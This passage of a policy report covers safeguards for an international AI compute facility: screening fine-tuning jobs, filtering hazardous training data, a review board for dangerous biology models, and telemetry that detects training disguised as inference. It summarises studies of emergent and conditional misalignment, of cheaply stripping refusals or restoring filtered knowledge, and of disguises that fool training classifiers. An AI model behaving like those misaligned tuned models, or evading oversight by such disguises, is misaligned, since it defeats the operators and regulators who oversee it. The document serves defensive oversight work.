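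A pooled facility can agree on publication conditions with applicants before the work starts, which is milder than a ban. For controlled research, the division might get 60 days to review a paper and could withhold only the details that would let others copy a dangerous method. Applicants who rejected those terms could go elsewhere before investing any work. The agreement should also cover accidental discoveries, since a team studying crop disease might find a faster way to train any model. The draft already calls for secure channels to report such discoveries.

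Advance rulings would reduce the uncertainty further. Under the draft, researchers and organisations can ask the division whether a project is restricted. The facility could set a deadline for the answer and publish the reasoning without the technical details, so that later applicants could rely on it.

However, the technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A researcher who asked about a better optimiser would give the idea to the two countries best able to exploit it. So the facility should first request a ruling based only on the method's purpose and expected saving, and send the code only if the division cannot decide without it.

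## Fine-tuning and running powerful models held at the facility

Most applicants will want to use an existing model or adapt one to a language or profession, not invent a training method. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows this, because it halts large new training runs but leaves current models in use. The facility would therefore hold models that nobody could lawfully train again. One example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download and which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, five times the draft's limit. The facility could also host closed models, whose weights are secret, if their developers agreed.

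### Querying, fine-tuning and taking the weights

The simplest form of access is querying, in which users send requests to a model and get answers. With a fine-tuning service, users upload training data, the operator's machines adjust the model's weights, and users query the adjusted model without holding the weights themselves. With downloadable weights, users can run the model on their own computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives Claude 4 as an example of query access, GPT-5 of fine-tuning access and Llama 4 of downloadable weights.

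| Safeguard | Querying | Fine-tuning service | Taking the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending a user or withdrawing the model | Works | Works | Lost |
| Logging and filtering requests and answers | Works | Works, but the operator must test each tuned model | Lost |
| Refusals trained into the model | Work for most requests | Training can weaken them | The user can remove them |
| Leaving hazardous knowledge out of the original training | Works unless the request supplies the knowledge | Training can restore it, but the operator sees the data | The user can restore it unseen |

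The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the losses in the last column are permanent. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) warns that an evaluation of the original model does not carry over to altered versions.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards or add hazardous skills, so the operator has to screen each fine-tuning job, even when it trusts the applicant.

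### Side effects of narrow training

Applicants can also make a model harmful by accident. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws and did not mention them. The tuned model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, sometimes asserting that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful answers to these questions. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%.

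Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when they trained models on secure code, or when the user in the training examples had asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a class. They suspect that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the answers as well as their content. Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, and *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports it in four model families.

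Suppose the university group in application A wants to adapt its model to Amharic for Ethiopian clinics, and the group's 10 billion tokens include old medical leaflets with wrong doses. It is unclear how much harm the leaflets would do, because most of the experiments used training data that was at least partly machine-written. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) also cites an argument that training on narrow data alone is unrealistic. But the group might test only the model's Amharic and miss a change in its general behaviour.

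### Screening a fine-tuning job

The operator first asks applicants what the tuned model will do, who will use it, and whether those users need the weights or only the model's answers. There is little evidence on how often applicants misstate the purpose. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) mentions allegations that Meta's open models were used for military purposes although their licence forbade it. An honest statement can also be incomplete, because training a model for general science or cybersecurity may also give it dangerous skills. The stated purpose is most useful for deciding what to test for later.

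Next, the operator scans the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for text about biological threats. The filter searches each document for listed keywords and passes any document with two or more to a small language model, which judges the content. It took a day and a half on 80 H100s to process the data for training runs of 550 billion tokens. At that rate, application A's data would take about 40 minutes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that the language model finds 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous, so staff would have to clear many false alarms. For application A, they would also need a keyword list in Amharic.

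Scanning documents individually cannot detect harm that isn't visible in any one of them. The Nature paper *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a model that became misaligned after training on number sequences generated by another misaligned model, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations. The operator should therefore ask which model generated any synthetic data.

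The operator can also limit which parts of the model may change. A common method, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a table of weights W, the tuned version is

W′ = W + B × A

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 8,192 rows and columns and the narrow side is 32, B and A together hold about 524,000 numbers, compared with 67 million in W. The operator can store this addition separately and remove it if something goes wrong. A small change can still do harm, however. The Qwen models in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* had additions of this width, and they still became less aligned.

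After training, the operator compares the tuned model with the original. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tests an AI agent on this task, using eight harmful fine-tuned models and five harmless ones. It measures how often the agent flags the harmful models when the threshold is set to give false alarms in 1% of audits of harmless models.

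| What the agent could use | Share of audits that caught the harmful model |
|---|---|
| A standard safety test | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| The data, both models and the standard test | 35.6% |
| The data, both models, and tests that the agent adapted to the data | 47.7% |
| The same, plus summaries of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

If 10 of every 1,000 fine-tuning jobs were harmful, an agent that matched the best of these results would catch five or six of them and raise about ten false alarms. This estimate is uncertain because the five harmless models were audited only 20 times each, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm in 100 audits. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false alarms, the agent with summaries and code caught only 6.2%, while the one without them caught 45.3%. Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, and newer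 models may do better.

Ordinary test questions can miss harmful behaviour in a fine-tuned model. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of one-fifth flawed code and four-fifths harmless conversation. The model gave almost no harmful answers to standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were harmful when it was told to use a format that resembled code. Further training on 10,000 harmless examples did not reliably remove such behaviour. The operator should therefore include test questions that look like the training data. For application A, these would be medical questions in Amharic, laid out like the leaflets.

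The tuned weights stay inside the facility until they pass the tests. This gives the operator time to act on the results, but a harmful model that passes will leave the facility, and nobody can recall it.

The last step is to monitor how a model is used, which the operator can do only while the weights stay at the facility. Egler and colleagues think monitoring might catch more harmful models, but they did not test this. The operator should look at an account's whole history, because a harmful project can consist of requests that each seem harmless.

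### Leaving hazardous material out of the original training

A model is harder to misuse if it never learned the hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text about biological threats removed. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents, and filtering took less than 1% of the total computation. The models trained on filtered data did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

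Someone with the weights and suitable data can undo this protection for less than $100, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens), or three seconds on the invented facility. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could use hazardous information included in the request.

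Maiwald and colleagues tried the same approach on models of protein sequences with up to 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their other abilities almost unchanged. Restoring the lost performance in the largest model cost $47 to $79 in computing time. Leaving out viruses alone would therefore not make a model like the one in application C safe to publish.

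A more active method trains the model to be bad at a subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They filtered out medical text and, at intervals during training, adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of it. For a model with 1 billion parameters, undoing this took 20 times as much further training as undoing filtering alone. But that was still only about 2 million tokens, roughly the length of 15 books. (This figure is not comparable with O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million, because the two teams used different models and measured recovery differently.)

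These defences protect a model better inside a facility than when anyone can download it. A filtered model can relearn the missing material only from data that someone gives it, and the operator of a fine-tuning service can scan that data before training. Application A would train on more than 30 times as many tokens as O'Brien and colleagues used in their tests, so the scan would matter even if its base model had been filtered.

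### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. They trained versions of the model to stop refusing requests and to do as well as possible at biology or cybersecurity.

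The refusals almost disappeared, with no loss of ability. The biology version improved substantially but did worse than the closed model o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests. The cybersecurity version barely improved and could not break into any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that neither version reached the company's "High" risk level (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

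OpenAI had also roughly halved several sets of biology-related data before training gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on its biology scores. Filtering seems to work better when it is thorough, as in *Deep Ignorance*.

They acknowledge that their training data was limited and their software tools were simple, so a real attacker might do better. They also justified releasing gpt-oss partly by comparing it with other open models. They point out that this reasoning is flawed, because a series of releases could each add only a little risk and together reach a dangerous level.

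The facility should run a test like this once for each model it hosts and use the results for every applicant. At Maiwald and colleagues' price of $4 per H100-hour, a million dollars buys 25 hours on the whole machine. That is about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the draft agreement allows for fine-tuning, so the operator would need the exception for safety evaluations. For individual fine-tuning jobs, comparing the fine-tuned model with the original is more realistic.

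### Running a model without changing it

Some models are dangerous without fine-tuning. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had strong security controls, and AISI had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

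AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, and nobody was defending the network. The results therefore show what the models can do, but not how well the safeguards work in public use. But anyone who obtained such a model without its safeguards could use it for cyberattacks, and the FLOP ledger would record no training. The monitoring in Scher and colleagues' draft would not help much either, because its first step is to distinguish training from inference, and running the model this way is inference.

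Leaving cyberattacks out of the training data may not prevent a model from gaining attack skills. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees these skills as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy.

The operator therefore has to screen even small inference jobs by what the model can do. For the most capable models, it should keep logs, filter requests and answers, and block connections to outside networks so that an agent cannot reach a real target. It should never hand over the weights of any model that could do what the Astra models did.

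Open models are not far behind closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open model for cyberattacks that it had tested by mid-2026, performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. A treaty that stopped large training runs would also keep new open models from catching up.

### Verified users and built-in refusals

Refusals apply to everyone who queries a model and need no staff, but the model usually cannot identify the user. A hospital's security team and a criminal may both ask how to break into the hospital's network. Defenders need these skills, and the UK government describes its own trials of frontier models for cyber defence in *When AI Leaves the Lab*. A model that cannot distinguish the two users will either refuse the security team or help the criminal.

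With verified access, the operator decides who may use a sensitive ability. It has already checked applicants' identities and owners, so it could also check their professional role and whether they have permission to test a particular network. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a version for dual-use knowledge, in which a model trained on filtered data can consult a restricted database only for trusted users. A verified user can still lie, lend out an account or change sides.

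*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) proposes building the distinction into the weights. Anyone can run the released model in its public form, and a secret key rearranges the weights to unlock further abilities. But the models had at most 650 million parameters, and a stolen key would be as hard to take back as the weights.

The facility should keep refusals and filters on for ordinary accounts and let verified specialists use a less restricted version of a model for a named project, with full logging and no access to the weights. If a specialist misused it, the operator could at least identify and suspend the account.

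### Application A

The group's base model is already public, so the facility cannot keep it from anyone. The facility also could not prevent the fine-tuning, because an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could do it in about eight days. Removing the model's safeguards would take far less computation than adapting it to Amharic.

Screening still has some value. The group may not know that its leaflets could change the model's general behaviour, and the operator has the staff and software to check. Screening also lets the operator avoid helping with work it would refuse if it knew the contents, and stop a large job that would be impractical on 16 chips. But the checks have to be quick. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. If screening took months, the group would probably buy its own chips, and perhaps nobody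 would test the result.

The operator should approve application A, scan the data, ask the group to correct or remove the leaflets with wrong doses, and compare the tuned model with the original in English and Amharic. If the model passes, the group may take and publish the weights. If it fails, the group can fix the data and train again, and both runs would count in the ledger.

A closed model with the same abilities would need stricter terms, because its weights are not already public. The group could fine-tune it through the service and give the clinics accounts to query it, but the weights would stay at the facility.

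## Running a review board for dangerous projects

Even if a health ministry runs the laboratory behind application C, someone has to judge whether its biological sequence model is too dangerous to train. The ledger does not help with this because the model is small. Committees in the United States have made similar judgments about biological experiments since 2012, and they are the closest precedent for a shared facility's review board.

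### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The US government, which had helped pay for the work, asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether the teams should publish.

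In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals print the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. In March 2012, after considering revised manuscripts, it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to do the same with Fouchier's. By then Fouchier had made clear that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die of it. The government had also found no workable way to send the withheld details only to people who needed them. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained that the briefings before the March votes had been one-sided. Both papers appeared in full by June.

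The board came in too late to have good options, because the viruses already existed and many people had seen the manuscripts. A facility that reviewed a model only after training would have the same problem, so a facility's board has to decide before the training job starts.

### From listed agents to a ban

The government published its first oversight policy on 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second meeting on the flu papers. The policy covered 15 agents and toxins, including Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, and seven effects experiments might have on them, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist a vaccine. Work that combined a listed agent with a listed effect, and that could be misused, needed a plan to reduce the risk.

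A second policy, in force from 2015, gave the first decision to the researcher's own institution, where a committee of at least five people judged whether a project was dual-use research of concern. If it was, the institution had 90 days to send the funder a draft plan, which could change the experiment, tighten security or restrict what the researchers published.

Researchers could usually tell from the list whether they needed a review, but the list left out the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. In 2014 the government paused funding for some experiments on those viruses and on influenza. In 2017 it replaced the pause with a health department committee that would review projects before funding if they were "reasonably anticipated" to create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen.

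By 2022 that committee had reviewed only three projects. Critics thought too many projects were going unreviewed. The rules exempted vaccine development and disease surveillance, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found in 2023 that the department had not explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby had also objected that the committee kept its reasoning secret. Defenders replied that few scientists do such work, and that many change their plans before a proposal reaches the committee. Outsiders cannot tell from the number of reviews which side is right, because they did not see which projects the funders' staff had decided not to refer.

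A grant to the EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, shows how a condition can fail when it relies on researchers to report results that would halt their own work. Staff at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, decided the project did not fall under the funding pause, but as a precaution they told the researchers to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly. EcoHealth said it had reported the result in 2018.

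In May 2024 the government issued a broader policy with a much longer list of agents and nine effects. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. NIH then ended support in certain foreign countries for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous, and suspended such research elsewhere. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects were suspended, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

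The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement on 20 July 2026. Its seven outcomes are nearly the same as the seven effects of 2012, but they now apply to any biological agent. The government will not fund research that is likely to produce one of these outcomes and could seriously harm society.

| Policy | What it covers | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | 15 agents and seven effects | Review and a plan to reduce the risk |
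| 2017 | Pathogens made more likely to cause a pandemic | Federal review before funding |
| 2024 | Many more agents and nine effects, plus pandemic pathogens | Institutional review, with federal review for the pandemic pathogens |
| 2026 | Any agent and seven outcomes | No federal funding for dangerous work, and federal review of doubtful cases |

### The American procedure in late 2026

Under the new policy, the lead researcher first states in writing whether the project might produce a prohibited outcome. If it might, an institutional committee of at least five experts helps weigh the risks and benefits. If the funder is interested, the committee and the researcher write a full assessment and a plan, which go to a single federal board. The board has 90 days, where practicable, to make a recommendation, or 30 for an urgent case. The institution checks the plan at least once a year. A researcher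 whose work turns out to be prohibited must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

The risk plan now has to change the experiment so that no prohibited research takes place, whereas under the older policies it could let dangerous work go ahead with safeguards.

The policy also lets the federal board audit up to 25% of researchers' statements that their work is harmless each year. If an audit always exposed a lie, a researcher who submitted three false statements would have up to a 58% chance of getting caught (1 − 0.75³). An institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years because of false statements.

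*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from ASPR, the health department's emergency preparedness office, presents the policy as one clear standard that replaces several subjective ones. Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter oversight, thinks the policy could turn out too loose or too strict, 虎嗅网 reports. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall believes it is meant to frighten researchers away from infectious diseases altogether. The American Society for Microbiology said the country should invest in safe laboratories and training rather than risk banning research that helps detect and treat disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

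The delay itself has been harmful. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects on hold until the agency issues its own rules, which were due by 17 November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still showed them as paused. By then, some scientists had waited about a year and a half. A pooled facility should have its board and rules ready before it accepts applications, and should not suspend a whole field while it writes them.

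### What changes when the project is an AI model

The American rules would largely not cover application C. The United States Government policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it designs new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person "of concern" takes part. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology, but this would not amount to reviewing individual projects. The 2024 policy had at least encouraged institutions to oversee computational models of this kind voluntarily.

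This exemption makes some sense for a funder of laboratories, because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. It makes less sense for a computing facility, which can intervene only while the work is still on the computer.

AI also has no agreed list of dangerous experiments. Virologists argue about which experiments are worth the risk, but for over a decade they have used roughly the same list of seven effects to identify the dangerous ones. An AI list might include models that design toxins or break into networks, but most general-purpose models can do a little of both. Even in biology, the government has moved from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on the potential consequences of the research, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026).

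Reviewing projects by their likely consequences requires experts who can foresee them. The test in the American policy is whether scientists in the field would expect a harmful outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". A virologist can often give a useful answer for a planned mutation, though the ferret experiments surprised people. Experts may not be able to give a good answer for an AI model before it is trained. Few would have predicted that training GPT-4o on flawed computer code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, as Betley and colleagues found.

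AI projects can also move faster than virus research. A yearly check suits a laboratory that grows viruses for three years, but the facility could train the model in application C in four hours if it used all its compute, and the applicant could then copy the weights in minutes. The facility's board therefore needs to schedule checks by event, such as the halfway point of training, as well as by date.

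### Two models closer to computing

EuroHPC already has a large committee, the Access Resource Committee, that helps decide who gets computer time. EuroHPC's executive director appointed 91 members on 25 August 2026 for two years, renewable once, according to EuroHPC JU's *The Access Resource Committee Bureau holds inaugural meeting* (2026). They assess the scientific peer review of every access proposal, and a bureau of up to 22 members coordinates the work. Members act in a personal capacity, independently of their employers and states.

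EuroHPC JU ranks proposals for its largest allocations by excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. None of these criteria covers danger, so an excellent proposal for a hazardous model could rank first. The committee is therefore a better guide to staffing a board than to what the board should ask. Applicants may also wait up to six months after a cut-off date for access to the machines.

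Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review comes closer to assessing projects for danger. Bernstein and colleagues described it in 2021, after a one-year trial with the university's AI grants. Researchers wrote a short statement of how their project might harm society and what they would do about it. A panel of faculty from several disciplines read the statement and, where necessary, sent comments and asked for changes. The university released the money only after the researchers completed the process.

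The panel handled 41 proposals in its first year. In a survey, every researcher who replied was willing to use the process again, and 58% said it had influenced their project's design. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. The panel's most common concerns included dual use and harm to minority groups. The survey measured researchers' opinions of the process, not whether it prevented harm.

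Stanford's panel was meant to improve projects, and the researchers had little reason to deceive it. Some applicants to a pooled facility will have a reason to deceive its board, so that board must also be able to refuse projects. Requiring a short statement before any access would still work well there, because it puts little burden on honest applicants and lets the operator hold anyone who lies to what they wrote.

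### How often reviewers disagree

Reviewers often reach different conclusions about the same work. Pier and colleagues (2018) asked 43 scientists to assess 25 cancer research grant applications that NIH had eventually funded. Two scores for the same application were, on average, no closer than two scores for different applications. All the applications were fairly good, which made them harder to tell apart. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 26% of them. When the organisers repeated the test in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23%.

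These reviewers were judging quality, and there is much less evidence on how consistently people judge danger. The board's handling of the flu papers is not reassuring. It reversed its unanimous recommendation after about four months, partly because the evidence had changed, and a third of the members who voted still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper. A single reviewer should therefore not be able to clear a dangerous project or refuse a harmless one.

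### From questionnaire to recheck

The facility could combine these models into one procedure.

| Step | Who does it | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Applicant | With the application |
| Triage | Two members of staff, separately | 7 |
| Expert review | Three specialists from a larger pool | 35 |
| Conditions | Reviewers and applicant | 60 |
| Decision | Board of nine | 75 |
| Recheck | Staff, with the board if needed | At points set in the decision, and every year |

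Every applicant would fill in the questionnaire, whatever the size of the job. It should fit on two pages and ask about facts that somebody can check:

- What data will the model learn from, and does any of it concern pathogens, toxins, weapons or attacks on computers?
- Does the data link a design to its effect, for example a mutation to how well a virus spreads?
- What will the finished model be able to do that existing public models cannot?
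- Who will receive the weights and the outputs?
- Will anyone build or grow what the model designs, and who oversees that work?

At triage, either staff member should be able to send a project to the experts without the other's agreement. Suppose that the facility receives 2,000 applications a year, and that each staff member spots 70% of the dangerous projects and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. If their mistakes are independent, then together they catch

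1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91%

of the dangerous projects and refer about 195 harmless ones. If both had to agree, they would catch only 49%. The other 1,800 or so applicants would hear within a week that they need no further review. Staff should also audit a random share of the projects they clear, as the American policy allows.

Reviewing each of 200 projects three times takes 600 reviews a year. If the pool of reviewers were as large as EuroHPC's committee, each member would have to write six or seven, which is manageable if the facility pays them. The reviewers should write their opinions before they talk to each other, so that one confident colleague does not sway the rest. If all three agree that a project is harmless, it can go ahead. Otherwise, it goes to the board.

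The board needs expertise in both the models and the harms they could cause. The American policy names more than a dozen fields for its federal board, including microbiology, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement, but not machine learning. The facility's board might have three machine-learning researchers, two biologists, a chemist, a computer security specialist, a public health official and a lawyer or ethicist. No more than two should come from any one country, partly to keep leading states and firms from using the board against competitors. Like EuroHPC's committee members, they should act in a personal capacity and serve two-year terms, renewable once.

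A member should withdraw from any case that involves their employer, a funder, a recent co-author, or a company in which they hold shares. The rule should also cover rivals, since someone who works on a competing protein model may gain from a refusal. The board should publish its members' names and interests. According to Harvard Medical School, NIH has published the membership of American biosafety committees since June 2025 and expects institutions to post the committees' minutes. Under a draft by NIH (2026), each institution would keep its current membership list on its own website. The facility could also publish the board's minutes, without details that would help someone build a weapon.

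The number of votes required for approval makes a large difference. Suppose that each of nine members recognises a dangerous project 70% of the time and wrongly objects to a harmless one 20% of the time, and that their errors are independent.

| Votes needed to approve | Dangerous projects refused | Harmless projects refused |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 90% | 2% |
| 6 of 9 | 97% | 9% |
| 9 of 9 | Almost all | 87% |

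Six votes seems a reasonable threshold for a board that sees only difficult cases. Fouchier's paper, with 12 votes out of 18, would just have passed under the same two-thirds rule. Letting any member block a project would also stop most harmless work. In practice the members' errors will be related, because they read the same documents and attend the same briefings. As a partial remedy, suggested by Osterholm's complaint, the board should hear from an outside critic of each project as well as from the applicant.

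If the board misses its deadline, the project should not start automatically, but the chair should have to tell the applicant in writing what is causing the delay. For a declared disease outbreak, the board could decide within 30 days, the period the American policy sets for emergencies. An applicant who is refused should get written reasons and be able to appeal to people who did not make the decision.

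### Application C before the board

Suppose the health ministry's laboratory answers the questionnaire honestly. It wants to train the model on a trillion tokens of DNA and protein sequences, including some from viruses that infect people. It would add its own unpublished measurements of how thousands of mutations affect how well a virus escapes antibodies and spreads. It wants to develop a vaccine that keeps working as the virus changes.

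The main concern is the measurements of mutations' effects, because the model could learn from them which changes make a virus more dangerous. Viral sequences alone are available for anyone to download. The measurements also relate directly to two of the seven outcomes in the American policy, weakening immunity and increasing transmissibility. Both staff members refer the project on the first day, despite its small size.

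The three experts disagree. The virologist supports the project because vaccine designers need to know which mutations escape antibodies. The biosecurity specialist would refuse it, since the same predictions would help someone design a virus that defeats the vaccine. The machine-learning reviewer cannot say how far the model would generalise to other viruses, and proposes a smaller version first.

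Removing all viral data would be the simplest condition, but it would defeat the project's purpose, and Maiwald and colleagues showed that someone with the weights could easily undo the removal. The reviewers could instead ask the laboratory to leave out the measurements of how well the virus spreads, which a vaccine designer needs less, and to keep the antibody data for the one family of viruses that the vaccine targets. The weights would stay at the facility, where named staff could query the model and the operator would log the requests. The laboratory could take vaccine designs out of the facility after a biologist had checked them, and would need approval from its national biosafety authority before making any altered virus.

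The laboratory would also train a 1-billion-parameter version before the full model. Training it on 100 billion tokens would take 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or about two and a half minutes on the whole facility. Reviewers could then test whether it predicts the effects of mutations in virus families for which it had no measurements. Accurate predictions would be a reason not to train the full model, but inaccurate ones would be only weak reassurance, because the full model might still learn to predict these effects.

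With those conditions, the board might approve the project by seven votes to two. The operator would give the laboratory 1,000 chips instead of the whole machine, so that the full run takes about 42 hours, and would pause the run after each quarter to repeat the test. Before training starts, the board would write down the score that would end the run. Facility staff would run the tests, so the laboratory would not have to report evidence against itself, as EcoHealth had to. If the model exceeded the limit at the halfway point, the operator would lock the saved weights and the board would meet again to decide whether to delete them.

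## Checking that the approved job is the one that runs

Approving application A does not stop the university group from running something else on its 64 chips. The operator could read the group's code, but applicants may want to keep their code secret, and a reviewer can easily miss a few changed lines in a large program. Measurements that do not require reading the code are a simpler place to start.

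### What the operator can see from outside

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud providers could help enforce AI rules, sorts the information that providers can collect into several levels.

| Level | Examples | Can a user distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, but the job will probably run more slowly |
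| Machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Yes, but the job will probably run more slowly |
| Job | Code, data and settings | Providers normally cannot inspect these |

The billing records alone put an upper bound on hidden training. Even at full theoretical speed, application A's 64 chips could do only 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP in two days at 16-bit precision. Whatever it ran, the group could not train anything near the limit of 10^24 FLOP.

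Billing is a less useful check on large inference accounts. At 40% utilisation, 100 chips can do 10^23 FLOP in a month, which is the most the draft agreement allows for changing an existing model. The operator therefore needs to know whether those chips are being used for inference or training.

### Why training leaves a physical trace

Answering a question takes only a forward pass, in which the chip sends data through the model's layers. Training adds a backward pass, in which the chip works back through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. The backward pass accounts for four of the six operations per parameter in the training formula, so training uses roughly three times as much energy per token as inference.

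The chip then updates the weights. This step mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and found that the update was the clearest sign of training. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen.

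During a large training run, the chips calculate at the same time and then pause to combine their results, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls about once a second. An inference service draws power less regularly because requests arrive at random. It also exchanges more data with computers outside the cluster, while the chips in a training run communicate mostly with each other.

Workload classification infers the type of job from measurements of a chip's activity, such as how much arithmetic it does for each byte it moves from memory. A single measurement proves little, because some inference looks like training. Processing a long prompt, for example, also keeps a chip busy with arithmetic. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, measured arithmetic per byte for 286 non-training jobs and found that about 35% fell within the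 range typical of training. Classification therefore has to consider how the measurements change over time.

### Testing a classifier on disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari carried out 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200. Once a second, they recorded nine signals that the chips already report: how busy the processor and memory are, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in and out. Their classifier used 30 seconds of readings at a time to judge whether a workload was training. It was right 98.2% of the time, caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training.

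In 421 of the runs, the researchers had disguised training as something else. In each of five rounds, they invented new disguises and then retrained the classifier on them. The classifier caught every case of a disguise once it had seen examples of it. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% in the hardest test, which used unfamiliar disguises designed by someone who had studied its inner workings. The operator should therefore keep the details of its classifier secret and retrain it often.

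Disguises also slow training down. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so a user with a fixed allowance of chip time would have to give up that much training to stay hidden.

In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips. Such training was easier to detect than disguised training on one chip because the traffic between chips also revealed it. This is encouraging for larger jobs, but the test machines had at most eight chips, and application B would need 10,000 for 38 hours.

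### 316 alarms for ten hidden runs

Suppose that users declare 10,000 jobs as inference and that ten of them are really training. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the classifier would flag

10 × 0.989 ≈ 10 hidden training runs

9,990 × 0.0306 ≈ 306 honest jobs

Only about 3% of the 316 alarms would be real. The classifier's high accuracy is misleading here because hidden training is rare, but 62% of the runs in the experiment were training. If the ten users used the best disguise, the classifier would catch about four of them and still flag the 306 honest jobs.

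This calculation also treats each job as a single 30-second window. An honest job that lasts a day has 2,880 windows, and an error rate of 3.06% would flag 88 of them. The operator therefore needs a rule for combining the windows.

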